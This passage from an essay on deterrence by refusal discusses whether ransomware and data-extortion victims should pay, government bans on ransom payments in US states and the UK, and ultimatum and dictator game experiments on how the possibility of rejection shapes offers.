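Refusing to pay a gang that encrypts files can deter it for a slightly different reason than in Alice's case. The gang loses nothing by leaving the files locked, but it has already spent time and money breaking in. If it knew beforehand that a hospital would never pay, and had no other use for the hospital's files, it would not break in.

Publishing stolen files costs the gang almost nothing, so under Samin's rule for refusing some of the time, victims should almost never pay. If the gang can sell the files to other criminals, it makes money by carrying out the threat, and so resembles the strong bandits, who would attack even if no village ever paid.

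Paying a data thief may achieve nothing, whereas paying the bandits at least saved the farmers' lives. A victim who pays for deletion can't check whether the thief kept a copy, as they could immediately test a key bought to unlock encrypted files. In 2024, police found that the LockBit gang had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but another criminal group had samples of the data, which left Klue's customers exposed to further demands.

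Victims of data theft therefore have a good reason to refuse even if refusing deters nobody. Coveware thinks that doubts about what a payment buys are one cause of the falling payment rate. If so, many victims are refusing because they doubt that paying is worth the money, rather than to discourage gangs. Gangs that can resell data may keep stealing it even when victims don't pay.

### Banning payments by law

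A legal ban is one answer to Lapan and Sandler's problem, because it takes the decision away from the people under pressure. North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying ransomware gangs in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. There is little evidence on whether gangs then attacked schools and councils in those states less often. Sophos found that 72% of state and local government victims paid, more than in any other sector, but its survey wasn't designed to test the bans' effect.

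Britain plans to go further by banning ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced the ban on 3 December. The government expects criminals to lose interest in targets that can't pay. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to a consultation that began in January 2025 supported a targeted ban. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and didn't explain how the ban would be enforced.

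Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organizations that pay could face fines or other penalties. Such penalties make a threat to refuse more credible but don't guarantee refusal. A hospital that expected to lose £20 million while its systems were down might prefer to pay a £1 million ransom and risk a fine, and a gang could make the same calculation.

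The ban makes one group of refusers easy to recognize, since a gang can usually tell a hospital from a shop. It is less certain that gangs will take the ban into account. Zorz reports that participants at a workshop held by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had doubts because attackers are opportunistic and don't single out Britain. Private companies outside the ban could still pay, so gangs might turn to them, as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives. A security company executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine expected this, and added that many public bodies already had policies against paying.

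The government also plans to make medium and large businesses report attacks within 72 hours. This would help researchers distinguish a fall in payments from a fall in attacks, which nobody can do reliably while many victims don't report attacks. But if the ban and the reporting rule begin together, researchers will have no equally good count from before the ban.

### Offers that people can reject

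Experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of refusal. The dictator game is like the ultimatum game, except that the other player cannot refuse the offer. If proposers offer more in the ultimatum game, fear of refusal is a likely reason.

Proposers offer more when responders can refuse. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money, and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Dictator Games* (Christoph Engel, 2011) found that dictators, whose recipients cannot refuse, gave away about 28% on average. Comparing averages from different experiments is risky, but *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (Robert Forsythe and colleagues, 1994) tested both games and also found higher offers when responders could refuse. Much of what proposers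 offer still seems to come from generosity or habit, since dictators give money without any threat of rejection.

Low offers also earn the proposer less. With the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites for a $10 game, a proposer averages $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 by offering $3, and $1.80 by offering $1, so even a selfish proposer should stay close to an equal split.

In most of these experiments, the players are strangers who meet once. The proposer knows how people generally behave, but not what this responder will do, so anyone who rejects a low offer mainly protects other responders. *The Nature of Human Altruism* (Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, 2003) describes an experiment closer to the theory, in which some proposers could see how their responder had behaved before. Most responders demanded more when proposers could see their past behavior, as they should if a reputation for refusing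 is worth having.

The ultimatum game meets the condition that refusal must cost the other side, because a rejected proposer always loses his share. But the responder gives up much less than Bob. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 loses $2 and costs the proposer $8, while Bob loses $10,000 by refusing and costs Alice $500. People also become less willing to refuse when more money is at stake. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which villagers in India played for sums worth up to several months' wages. At the highest stakes, almost nobody rejected even a low offer.
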